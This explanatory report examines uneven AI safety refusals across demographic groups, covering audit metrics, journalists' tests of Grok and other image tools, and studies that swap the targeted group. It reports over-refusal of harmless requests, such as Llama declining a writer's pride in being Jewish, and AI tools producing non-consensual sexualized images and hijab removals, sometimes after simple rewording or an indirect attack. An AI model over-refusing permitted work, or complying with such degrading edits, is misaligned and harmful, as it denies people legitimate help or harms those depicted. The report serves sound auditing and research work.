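# Uneven coverage of AI safety refusals across demographic groups, and how to audit it

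## What a refusal is and how it can differ by group

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines a request. Companies train their chatbots and image generators to refuse requests for harmful material, such as abuse of an ethnic group or a sexual image of a real person, and many add separate filters to catch what the training misses. These protections can work better for some people than for others. For example, a system may refuse to write insults about one group but write the same insults about another.

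In one example from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), a language model received two requests for stereotypes that were identical except that one named Mexican people and the other French people. The model refused the first request and answered the second with a list. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pair, in which a model refused an attack on Black people but complied with the same attack on people with disabilities.

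Both examples use a counterfactual swap, in which an auditor changes only the group named in a request and compares the responses. One pair shows only that such a difference can occur. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second try, so auditors need many pairs to show a pattern. The target group is the group that a harmful request targets, and the requester is the real or simulated person who makes the request.

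### The layers behind a refusal

A refusal usually starts from a written policy. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) bars hateful content aimed at protected groups. The rule lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, then ends with "etc.", so it is unclear whether it covers age. A written policy also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as a target and concedes that its production models do not yet fully meet it.

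Safety training teaches the model to follow the policy. Developers give the model example requests with the responses they want, and often use a second model, the reward model, to score candidate answers so that training favours the higher-scoring ones. Users then send requests that match none of the examples, so the model has to generalize from its training.

Safety filters are programs separate from the model. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of these filters in Southeast Asian languages, the most common setup blocks a harmful request before it reaches the model and returns a fixed refusal. Image products may have several filters in a row. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against policy before passing it on, and a monitor that checks both the text and images going into the generator and the finished picture before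 the user sees it.

An outside tester often cannot tell which of these layers produced a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy could partly check this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro because its safety filter is adjustable. They ran their harmful requests with the filter off, and again with it set to block only content with a high probability of harm. The mix of refusals and compliant answers barely changed, which suggests that most of the refusals did not come from that filter.

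A patch is a change that a developer makes to training, filters or rules after a particular failure, often a publicized one. In one publicized failure, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women into sexualized images. How many other cases a patch covers depends on whether the developer changes the training, the filters or the rules.

The wording of a policy determines which groups it covers. A new rule about "real people" covers everyone, while a rule that names one group leaves coverage of the others unchanged. Neither rule has any effect until developers update the training or filters to match.

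Developers can add the failed requests to the training examples, with refusal as the right answer, or update the reward model to score the bad response lower. Suppose that every new example concerns a woman. A model will handle all of them correctly whether it has learned to refuse sexualized edits of anybody or to refuse when the request mentions a woman. Only a test on men, or on another group missing from the examples, would show which rule it learned. OpenAI lists this general problem among the reasons its models depart from the Model Spec: a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in situations that training did not include.

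Filters can have the same weakness, depending on how they work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its real-time filters as versions of Claude that are either prompted or specially fine-tuned to detect particular violations. A developer can widen a prompted filter by rewriting a sentence of its instructions, and the change should reach every group the sentence covers if the underlying model applies it evenly. A fine-tuned filter learns from examples and may learn them too narrowly. Anthropic also lists adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with each conversation, as one of its remedies. This is quicker than retraining, but which groups the change covers still depends on the wording and on how the model interprets it.

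A patch's spillover is the change it causes for groups other than the one that prompted it. Spillover may protect those groups, but it may also increase refusals of harmless requests that mention them.

### Four ways coverage can be uneven

A safeguard can be divided into cells, each a combination of one policy rule, target group, language and type of request. One cell, for example, is the rule against hateful content, applied to elderly people, in Portuguese, in a request for a short story. A policy's coverage is the set of cells in which the system enforces it, while a test's coverage is the set of cells it has examined, which is usually much smaller. The benchmark that Brito and colleagues built has 16 target groups and two languages, but it includes only 13 of the groups in English and nine in Portuguese, or 22 of the 32 possible pairs. Chinese people appear only in English and elderly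 people only in Portuguese, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how well a model protects elderly people from abuse in English.

**Target group.** The two matched pairs above show this kind of unevenness, which ordinary safety reporting tends to hide. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 0.36% of OpenAI's test prompts for hateful images ended with a violating image that the safeguards would have let through. That figure is low, but it combines all groups, so readers can't tell whether the failures were spread evenly or fell on one community.

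**Requester.** A model may respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. Some of these differences are deliberate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, so a teenager and an adult making the same request may properly get different answers. Other differences are accidental. Khorramrouz and Levy cite earlier studies that gave the simulated user a persona and tested whether refusals changed. This is a different experiment from changing the target group.

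**Language.** *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six languages with little, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they had not simply stopped answering sensibly. Weaker refusals in a language are likely to leave its speakers less protected, since abuse aimed at Khmer speakers, for example, will often be in Khmer.

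Refusals can differ by group because of what the policy counts as harm, in which case the system may be doing exactly what its developer intended. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of two requests for an advertisement seeking a roommate in Brooklyn. If the user asks for "no white people", the model should write the advertisement without the racial exclusion. If the user asks for "no parents", the model should write it as requested. The rules also differ in whether they can be overridden. No user or developer can override the rule against hateful content, but a user can set aside the rule against ordinary abuse, so the model should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it. An auditor who swapped "white people" for "parents" would find a difference in treatment, but that difference comes from the policy, so anyone who objects to it should seek a change to the policy rather than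 retraining of the model.

### Rates, gaps and the mix of requests

To compare groups, researchers send a system many requests and have a judge, either a person or another model, label each response. The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that the system declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which it produces harmful content. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to respond to a writer who had only expressed pride in being Jewish. A gap is the difference between two groups in any one of these rates, in percentage points.

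Some responses fall between refusal and compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy call an answer a "partial refusal" if it complies with the request but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caution. In one of their examples, an essay on why Canadians should not hold significant roles in technology firms opens by rejecting stereotypes and then includes some. Brito and colleagues count a response as a failure whenever it contains the requested harmful content, even if it also includes warnings. This rule measures protection better, because a reader can delete the warnings and still use the harmful content.

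The refusal rate on harmful requests and the harmful compliance rate also don't have to add up to 100%, because a system can answer a harmful request harmlessly. In OpenAI's test of hateful image prompts, 87.7% ended with a safe picture and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. Someone who looked only at the blocked share would think the product had almost no protection against such prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models (r = −0.032), so a model that refuses more harmless requests is not necessarily safer. On one set of test requests, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless ones and still produced harmful content for 11.7% of the harmful ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both figures were below 1%.

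Comparisons between groups can also mislead, because requests that mention one group may be harmful more often than requests that mention another. The invented figures below illustrate this. Each group has 100 requests, and the system produces harmful content for every harmful request it does not refuse.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless requests | 50 | 20 |
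| Refusals of harmful requests | 48 | 48 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2 | 2 |
| **Refusal rate, all requests** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Harmful compliance rate | 4% | 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | 4% | 10% |

The refusal rates are equal, yet a harmful request aimed at group B is ten times as likely to succeed. Members of group B, or anyone else with an innocent question about them, also meet more needless refusals. The arithmetic is simple. If *h* is the harmful share of the requests, *r* the share of harmful requests that the system refuses and *o* the over-refusal rate, then

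refusal rate = *h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *o*

This gives 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.50 for group A and 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50 for group B.

Overall refusal rates can also differ when the system treats both groups the same. If it refused 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones for both groups, its refusal rates would be 50% for group A and 77% for group B, a gap of 27 points, because more of group B's requests are harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this difference in the mix of requests with a weighted average. A simpler safeguard is to use the same requests for every group and report harmful compliance and over-refusal separately for each.

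### Two hypotheses about what systems learn

Brito and colleagues contrast two ways a model may learn to refuse abuse. It may learn a general concept of harm and apply it regardless of the target. Or it may learn protections tied to particular groups, because it saw many examples of refusals involving some groups and few involving others. The second possibility would explain why a model that can recognize abuse of one group fails to refuse the same abuse of another.

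If refusals rest on a general concept, a counterfactual swap should seldom change the response, and a patch for one group should also improve refusals for the others. An auditor could then test a handful of groups and have some confidence about the rest. If the protections are specific to particular groups, refusals should be strongest for the groups that appear most often in the training examples, and a patch should have little effect beyond the group it was made for. An auditor would then have to treat any untested cell as unknown.

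Al Hasan and Biswas lean towards the second account. They found that models protected prominent racial and religious groups strongly, sometimes to the point of over-refusal, but protected disabled people much less well. They suspect that safety datasets have focused on groups that get a lot of public attention, though they cannot confirm this from the models' behaviour alone, as they acknowledge.

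Brito and colleagues have evidence for both sides. Within a single model, the rate of safe responses differed by as much as 42 points between target groups, and they concluded that current training teaches group-specific safeguards. But they also gave a small model extra safety training with every request about Native Americans removed, and its harmful compliance rate on the removed requests fell from 68% to 27%. They think models can learn a general concept but present methods mostly fail to teach it. This may be right, but they included no harmless requests, so the small model may partly have learned to refuse more of everything.

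The choice may also be too stark. Aziz and colleagues examined their three models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used the well-resourced languages to derive a score that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The score still separated the two in the poorly resourced languages, including in many cases where the model failed to refuse. But harmful requests in those languages scored lower and were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. So a model can have a fairly general signal of harm but act on it unevenly. Aziz and colleagues varied the language, not the target group, so the same explanation may not hold for differences between groups.

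Other work on model internals has not settled whether refusals share one mechanism. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) recounts that researchers first traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, and that later studies found several. One of those studies derived a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and found that all of them produced refusals about equally well, differing mainly in how the model phrased them. This is some support for a shared mechanism, but such a mechanism could still receive a weaker signal for requests about one group than for requests about another.

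## What journalists found when they tested deployed image tools

In January 2026 the social network X restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, after users had employed them on a huge scale to undress women in photographs. Journalists then tested what Grok would still produce. Some concluded, on weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, that the restrictions protected women but not men. Later tests of religious head coverings found a clearer gap, which seems to come from the rules themselves.

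### Millions of images in eleven days

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X that replies to users' posts. A feature that appeared on December 29, 2025 let users alter real photographs, according to an article from The Independent on Newswav. Demand rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between December 31 and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

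The Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7 to estimate how many were sexualized images of women. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, a second classified those as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualized images of women, or at least 1.8 million over nine days.

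The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated from December 29 to January 8. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualized, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children.

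The larger figure includes men and children as well as women, it covers two more days, and the Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so subtracting the smaller estimate from it doesn't give the number of men. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) is a better guide. It analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. Most of the rest were presumably men, so men were a sizeable minority from the start.

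Some of the pictures counted may have been harmless. The Center did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The counts also don't show how often Grok complied with harmful requests for either sex. Women may predominate because users asked for pictures of women far more often, even if Grok complied with requests to undress men at the same rate.

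### What X restricted

On January 9 (January 8 in the Times's account), X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. But according to TechSpot (2026), free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app.

X announced a second restriction on January 14, after California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. According to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), X also promised to block such images for all users of Grok on X in places where they are illegal, such as the United Kingdom.

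The worldwide ban referred to "real people", which includes men as well as women, but it applied only to the Grok account on X. People could also reach Grok through its own app and website. Some reports described the change more broadly, such as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), which presented it as a block on Grok itself.

About a week after the restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Grok app and website still let users make sexual images privately.

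### The tests that followed

The technology site The Verge tested Grok in the UK almost immediately. According to TechSpot, The Verge found that X's apps and websites would still undress real women in images, often after a simple rewording of the request, including for free accounts. Grok also put men and inanimate objects in bikinis. A Futurism timeline (2026) lists January 15 reports from WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge that Grok's standalone app and website were still making photorealistic nude images of real people.

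Others found much the same over the next two weeks. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's mid-January finding that the overwhelming majority of the content Grok users generated showed nudity or sexual activity. CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* that on January 26 the tool still worked in the Grok app, and for verified X users in the UK, the United States and the European Union.

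Reuters ran the most systematic of these tests, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, to Grok. They invented scenarios in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

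In the first batch, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In the second batch, on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the product or from chance, and X and xAI did not answer its questions. Chance is a serious possibility because there were so few prompts. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no improvement or a slight worsening.

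Across both batches, Grok failed to produce a sexualized image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it gave no response, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person.

Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, so the requests were not unusually hard to recognize as harmful.

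In The Verge's best-known test, in early February, a male reporter uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) recounts that Grok did so free of charge in the app, on the website and through the chatbot interface on X. It also produced pictures of him in bikinis, fetish gear and sexual positions. The reporter wrote that Grok rarely resisted, although it sometimes returned a blurred image.

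In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of famous women. In the same investigation, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts WIRED tried. Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

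### Did the patch protect only women?

Some outlets read The Verge's test the way ProPakistani did in its headline, *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). Engadget was more careful, writing that Grok had "maybe" stopped undressing women without their consent.

The idea is plausible, since most of the publicized victims were women and a patch based on their cases could have been too narrow. It fits Conger and colleagues' observation that the Grok account had largely stopped putting women in bikinis, and The Verge's success in getting similar images of a man two weeks later.

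But those two observations come from different parts of the product. The Times was describing the public account on X, while The Verge's reporter used the app, the website and the chatbot interface. The Times reported that the restrictions had never covered the app or the website, so Grok might have undressed a woman there just as readily.

In mid-January, The Verge obtained undressed images of real women in the UK. In one prompt, Reuters asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a bikini without her permission, and it did. Reuters also obtained bikini pictures of a male colleague, but the published results aren't broken down by sex, so readers can't tell from them whether men or women were better protected.

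The reporter used photographs of himself, so the person shown had consented to the edits. This may have made no difference to Grok, since an uploaded photograph doesn't prove who uploaded it, but it makes his test harder to compare with those in which reporters stated that the subject objected.

An earlier test, by the technology site Gizmodo in August 2025, found the opposite difference. Grok's video generator made sexual deepfakes of famous women but showed men only taking off their shirts. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* calls this a gendered double standard. Whether Grok's safeguards protect men or women better may therefore depend on the feature and the date.

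It is fair to conclude that Grok kept undressing both men and women after the January restrictions, at least in some parts of the product. Whether it protected women better than men is unknown. A matched comparison would have used similar photographs of both sexes with the same wording, in the same part of the product and on the same day. Running it both before and after January 14 could have shown whether the patch caused any difference.

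### Hijabs, turbans and habits

Users also used Grok to target women's religious and cultural dress. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reviewed 500 Grok images from January 6 to 9. In about 5% of them, Grok had removed or added religious or cultural clothing on a woman at a user's request, most often Indian saris and modest Islamic dress. X's January rule concerned revealing clothing, so it did not address edits that only uncovered a woman's hair.

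In the autumn, Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman on X. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a full-length dress. The altered version exposed her hair and arms, and its caption read "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". It is unclear which software was used or whether Odoul altered the photograph himself.

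The Guardian responded by testing four chatbots with AI-generated pictures of people, and published its findings on October 1, 2026. The results below come from Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). A dash marks a combination for which neither source gives a result.

| | Hijab | Sikh turban | Nun's habit | Dress |
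|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed | Removed | Removed | Refused |
| Grok | Removed | – | – | Refused |
| Gemini | Refused, then removed after rewording | Refused, then removed after rewording | Removed | – |

The fourth chatbot, Claude, had no image tool. It answered that even with one it would not remove a real woman's hijab, because the edit could be used to harass or misrepresent her. This is weaker evidence than a refusal from a chatbot that could have made the edit.

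Grok's refusal to remove the dress was also partial. It offered to replace the dress with underwear, an edit close to those X had promised in January to prevent for real people.

ChatGPT removed all three head coverings, so its results give no sign that it protected one religion better than another. Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab and the turban, on the grounds that it could not alter real people without their consent, but removed the nun's habit. Gemini's safeguards may respond more to Muslim and Sikh dress than to Catholic dress, but the difference could just as easily be ordinary variation between answers. Gemini's stated reason doesn't explain it, since none of the people in the pictures was real.

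### A gap in what counts as harm

When the Guardian asked about the different treatment of the hijab and the dress, Grok described removing the hijab as a simple change of clothing or hair. ChatGPT said that removing a dress would expose the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. Such explanations are poor evidence of why a system refused, because a chatbot can give a plausible reason for almost anything it does. But these explanations fit the published rule on Grok, which defines the forbidden edit by how revealing the clothing is.

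Under a rule of that kind, a picture of a woman with her hair uncovered is not a violation, so the rule leaves out the harm of removing her hijab. A filter that checks finished pictures for nudity would correctly find none, and better training on the same rule would not help either. Grok's failure with men had a different cause. The words "real people" already covered men, but the product did not enforce the rule, at least in places where it applied.

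Eviane Leidig, who directs research at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told the Guardian that removing Muslim women's veils may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful". According to ChatGPT's later answers, exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can violate her privacy or religious practice. A rule based on nudity has the same wording for everyone but protects people unequally, because some women also regard showing their hair as exposure.

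The obvious remedy is to add religious dress to the rule, but it is hard to decide which edits to refuse. A ban on every edit that removes religious dress would stop an illustrator from redrawing an invented character, or a woman from seeing her own portrait without a headscarf. Tech Times UK notes that the Guardian's pictures did not show real people, so the results don't prove that each chatbot would remove the hijab from a real woman's photograph. A rule limited to real people who have not consented would avoid most of the unnecessary refusals, but the system would have to judge whether the person is real and whether she consented.

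Existing rules against hateful content, such as OpenAI's, might cover a request openly meant to humiliate a Muslim woman. But a user can ask the tool to remove her headscarf without stating that purpose, then add a hostile caption afterwards.

### When nobody asks for the removal

In a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 widely used, paid tools that generate images or professional headshots. Twenty-two removed the hijab entirely and replaced it with AI-generated hair. The other three were inconsistent, and sometimes kept a distorted or partial covering.

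Practice Source identifies her as Moazzam, of Berkeley Law, and reports her view that others could easily repeat the test because the apps are public. The result is more informative than a test of one chatbot because a fault in 22 products is unlikely to be one company's oversight. The 88% figure is the share of tools that removed a hijab, not how often they removed it. Some may remove it from every photograph and others from only a few.

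Headshot tools build a new portrait from the uploaded pictures, so they can remove a hijab without being asked. Refusals cannot prevent this because the user has made no harmful request, so the developer has to improve the generator instead.

People with visible differences have met a similar problem. Tech Times UK's *I Don't Know Who That Person Is* (2026) reports that an AI edit removed Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition from a workplace photograph. BBC Wales ran tests and found that several AI tools removed visible differences from images. One possible cause is that generators make unusual features look more like the faces and clothes that are most common in their training pictures. That would affect both hijabs and skin conditions, even if the tools had no rule about either.

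### What a spot test can establish

A spot test is a small set of trials on a live product, usually run to see whether it can fail. One harmful picture proves that it can, which is useful when a company has announced that it has prevented such pictures. The Verge showed within days, without a large sample, that X's new safeguards had gaps.

Published tests are a poor guide to how often image tools fail, because reporters choose prompts that are likely to expose a problem and may try again after a refusal. In Reuters's test, 82% of prompts succeeded, but many were written to be alarming, and the rate for ordinary users' requests could be higher or lower. Whether Gemini's treatment of the hijab counts as a refusal or a failure depends on whether the tester records the first attempt or the last. Editors are also more likely to publish a test that found a problem.

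A test that finds no failures is just as limited. ChatGPT and Gemini declined every prompt that Reuters tried in January, yet both removed a hijab in October. The January result was no evidence of how they would handle religious clothing. Even within a single cell, 100 refusals in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Outsiders can rarely identify the cause of a result, because they cannot see which layer of the product produced it. When a result changes between two dates, they may not know whether the company changed anything in between.

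To find a difference between groups, a tester has to hold everything else constant. Reuters had 98 prompts and photographs of nine people, both men and women, which was close to what this requires. If the reporters had sent every prompt with every person's photograph, they could have compared Grok's responses to photographs of men and photographs of women. Even then, nine people would have been too few to rule out that the result depended on the particular photographs.

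## Experiments that vary the group a harmful request targets

A reporter testing a live product can seldom change only the target group, but researchers who send a model thousands of written requests can come much closer. Four studies published between October 2025 and May 2026 measured how often language models refuse or fulfil harmful requests about different groups. All four found gaps, some very large. The results differ on which groups are poorly protected, partly because the researchers built their requests in different ways.

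### How the studies built their requests

Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 requests for harmful text from an existing, mostly machine-written dataset and turned each into a template with a blank for the group. They filled the blanks with 41 groups: five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities. The rest of the wording stays the same, so a gap in refusals between Sikhs and Buddhists, for example, can't be due to one group being named in worse requests.

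Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, also used fixed templates, but theirs are joke requests with two blanks. One blank is for the target, and the other is for the speaker, in whose voice the model should write the joke. Half of the 80 templates are requests for cruel jokes and half are for gentle ones.

Brito and colleagues created the MiJaBench benchmark to test more varied and realistic attacks. They collected 2,000 hateful sentences about each group in each language. A language model then worked each sentence into a longer request, set in an invented scenario and worded to get past safeguards. The scenarios and evasion techniques are the same for all groups, but each group has its own sentences.

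Al Hasan and Biswas also used different texts for each group. Their main group results come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences about 13 groups. About half of the sentences are hateful and the rest are harmless. They sent the sentences to the models without disguising them.

| | Requests per model | Groups | Models | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khorramrouz and Levy | 42,400 | 41, plus 24 combinations | 3 | None |
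| Kim and colleagues | 12,320 | 33 | 5 | Half |
| Brito and colleagues | 43,961 | 16 | 14 | None |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 250,951 from ToxiGen, plus three other sets | 13 | 21 (their tables list 22) | About half of ToxiGen |

### Which groups the models protected

Every request in Khorramrouz and Levy's set is harmful, so a high refusal rate means good protection. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Atheists and Christians had the next two lowest refusal rates in every model.

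Mexicans were among the three best-protected nationalities in all three models, while Americans, Canadians and French people were always near the bottom. The other well-protected nationalities varied by model: Chinese people and Iranians in GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese in Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians in Gemini. Among sexual orientations, all three models complied most readily with requests about heterosexual people, but they differed on which orientation they protected best.

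Llama and Gemini complied least often with requests about transgender men and women, and most often with requests about men and women. GPT-4o's compliance did not differ significantly between genders at the usual 0.05 threshold. The main text gives p = 0.087 and the appendix gives p = 0.209, but only the appendix value fits the published test statistic.

The published statistics suggest that any difference in how GPT-4o treated genders was small, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was none. Cramér's V measures the size of such a difference on a scale from 0, when responses do not depend on the group, to 1, when they depend on it completely. For gender, it comes to about 0.04 in GPT-4o and 0.33 in Llama. GPT-4o was less even-handed across religions (about 0.2) and nationalities (about 0.17), so a model's even treatment of one kind of group is weak evidence that it treats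 another kind evenly.

By the same calculation, Cramér's V for gender rose from about 0.19 to 0.28 when Gemini's adjustable safety filter was on, and the test statistics for the other three attributes at least roughly doubled. The filter may therefore have made Gemini's treatment of groups less even without making the model noticeably stricter on average. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each request only once and do not explore this possibility.

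They also combined identities, using half of the templates and 24 pairings of the most and least protected groups. When both groups were well protected, as with Mexican transgender men, the refusal rate usually fell between the rates for the two groups alone. Adding a transgender identity to a poorly protected nationality or religion often raised refusals sharply, and GPT-4o refused requests targeting some of these combinations more often than requests targeting transgender people alone. Overall, combinations of one well-protected and one poorly protected group were about as protected as the well-protected group alone.

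This is mildly reassuring, since having two identities did not generally leave people less protected. But the pairings covered only gender, nationality and religion. The study has no results for disability, age or race as such, so it cannot show how models respond to abuse of, for example, elderly Black women.

Weak refusals for one group can also endanger groups that a model appears to protect. In a further experiment, Khorramrouz and Levy tested an indirect attack on only one model, Llama, exploiting its uneven refusals. The attack produced harmful content about previously protected groups in roughly 89% of trials.

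### Jokes with the roles reversed

Kim and colleagues asked whether a model that refuses to write a wealthy person's joke about a poor person would also refuse a poor person's joke about a wealthy one. They counted a response as a refusal whenever it lacked the requested joke, even if it offered a gentler one instead. Their measure is the gap between the refusal rates in the two directions:

gap = | *R*(A→B) − *R*(B→A) |

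where *R*(A→B) is the refusal rate for jokes by A about B. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for the pair with the largest asymmetry in each of seven categories. The models generally refused more often when the first-named group was the target.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor / wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
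| Physically disabled / able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black / White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Gay / straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Female / male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish / atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Senior citizen / teenager | 31.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 1.3 |

Each refusal rate rests on only 80 requests, so some of the smaller gaps, such as GPT-4o's 10 points for age, may be chance, but the largest are far too big for that. The pattern also extends to groups whose relative standing is less obvious. On average, the four models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse. They refused 47% of requests for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20% for a janitor's joke about a lawyer.

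Models also varied in how they refused. When the request involved a White person joking about a Black person, GPT-4o refused flatly in 62.7% of cases. When the roles were reversed, it refused flatly in 25.0% of cases and more often offered a substitute joke.

These gaps overstate differences in protection because many of the refused requests were harmless. Claude's 67.5-point gap means it refused 54 more of the 80 requests when the poor person was the target. Only 40 of the templates ask for cruel jokes, so at least 14 of the extra refusals were for gentle ones. Claude was over-refusing gentle jokes about poor people, and probably also protecting them better from cruel ones. Separate results for cruel and gentle jokes would show how much of each gap is protection.

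Reversing the roles also changes two things at once, the target and the speaker. Kim and colleagues measured the speaker's part by repeating each request with no speaker named. Their speaker effect is

*S*(A→B) = *R*(A→B) − *R*(B)

where *R*(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B with no speaker. A positive value means that naming the speaker made the model stricter. If A→B is the direction with more refusals, the gap splits into two parts:

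gap = [*R*(B) − *R*(A)] + [*S*(A→B) − *S*(B→A)]

The part in the first bracket comes from the target alone, and for fat and skinny people it can be calculated from the published figures. GPT-4o refused a skinny person's jokes about fat people 43.75 points more often than a fat person's jokes about skinny people. Naming the speaker lowered refusals by 10 points in the first case and 1.25 in the second, which narrowed the gap by 8.75 points. With no speaker named, GPT-4o must therefore have refused jokes about fat people 52.5 points more often than jokes about skinny people. The same arithmetic gives about 34 points for Claude and DeepSeek, 39 for Gemini and 2.5 for Grok. At least for this pair, the target explains nearly all of the difference.

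The speaker's identity had the clearest effect on refusals when people joked about their own group. For all 33 identities, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini refused less often if the speaker belonged to the group. Describing the speaker as fat cut these four models' refusals of jokes about fat people by 31 to 45 points.

The effect of the speaker's identity is less certain when the speaker and the target belong to different groups. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight, and DeepSeek refused jokes about able-bodied people 30 points less often when the speaker was blind. Kim and colleagues interpret such results as a learned hierarchy of privilege, in which models are stricter with powerful speakers. But this doesn't explain why Claude also refused jokes about Christians 15 points more often when the speaker was Muslim or Hindu, or why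 Gemini refused jokes about fat people 21 points less often when the speaker was skinny.

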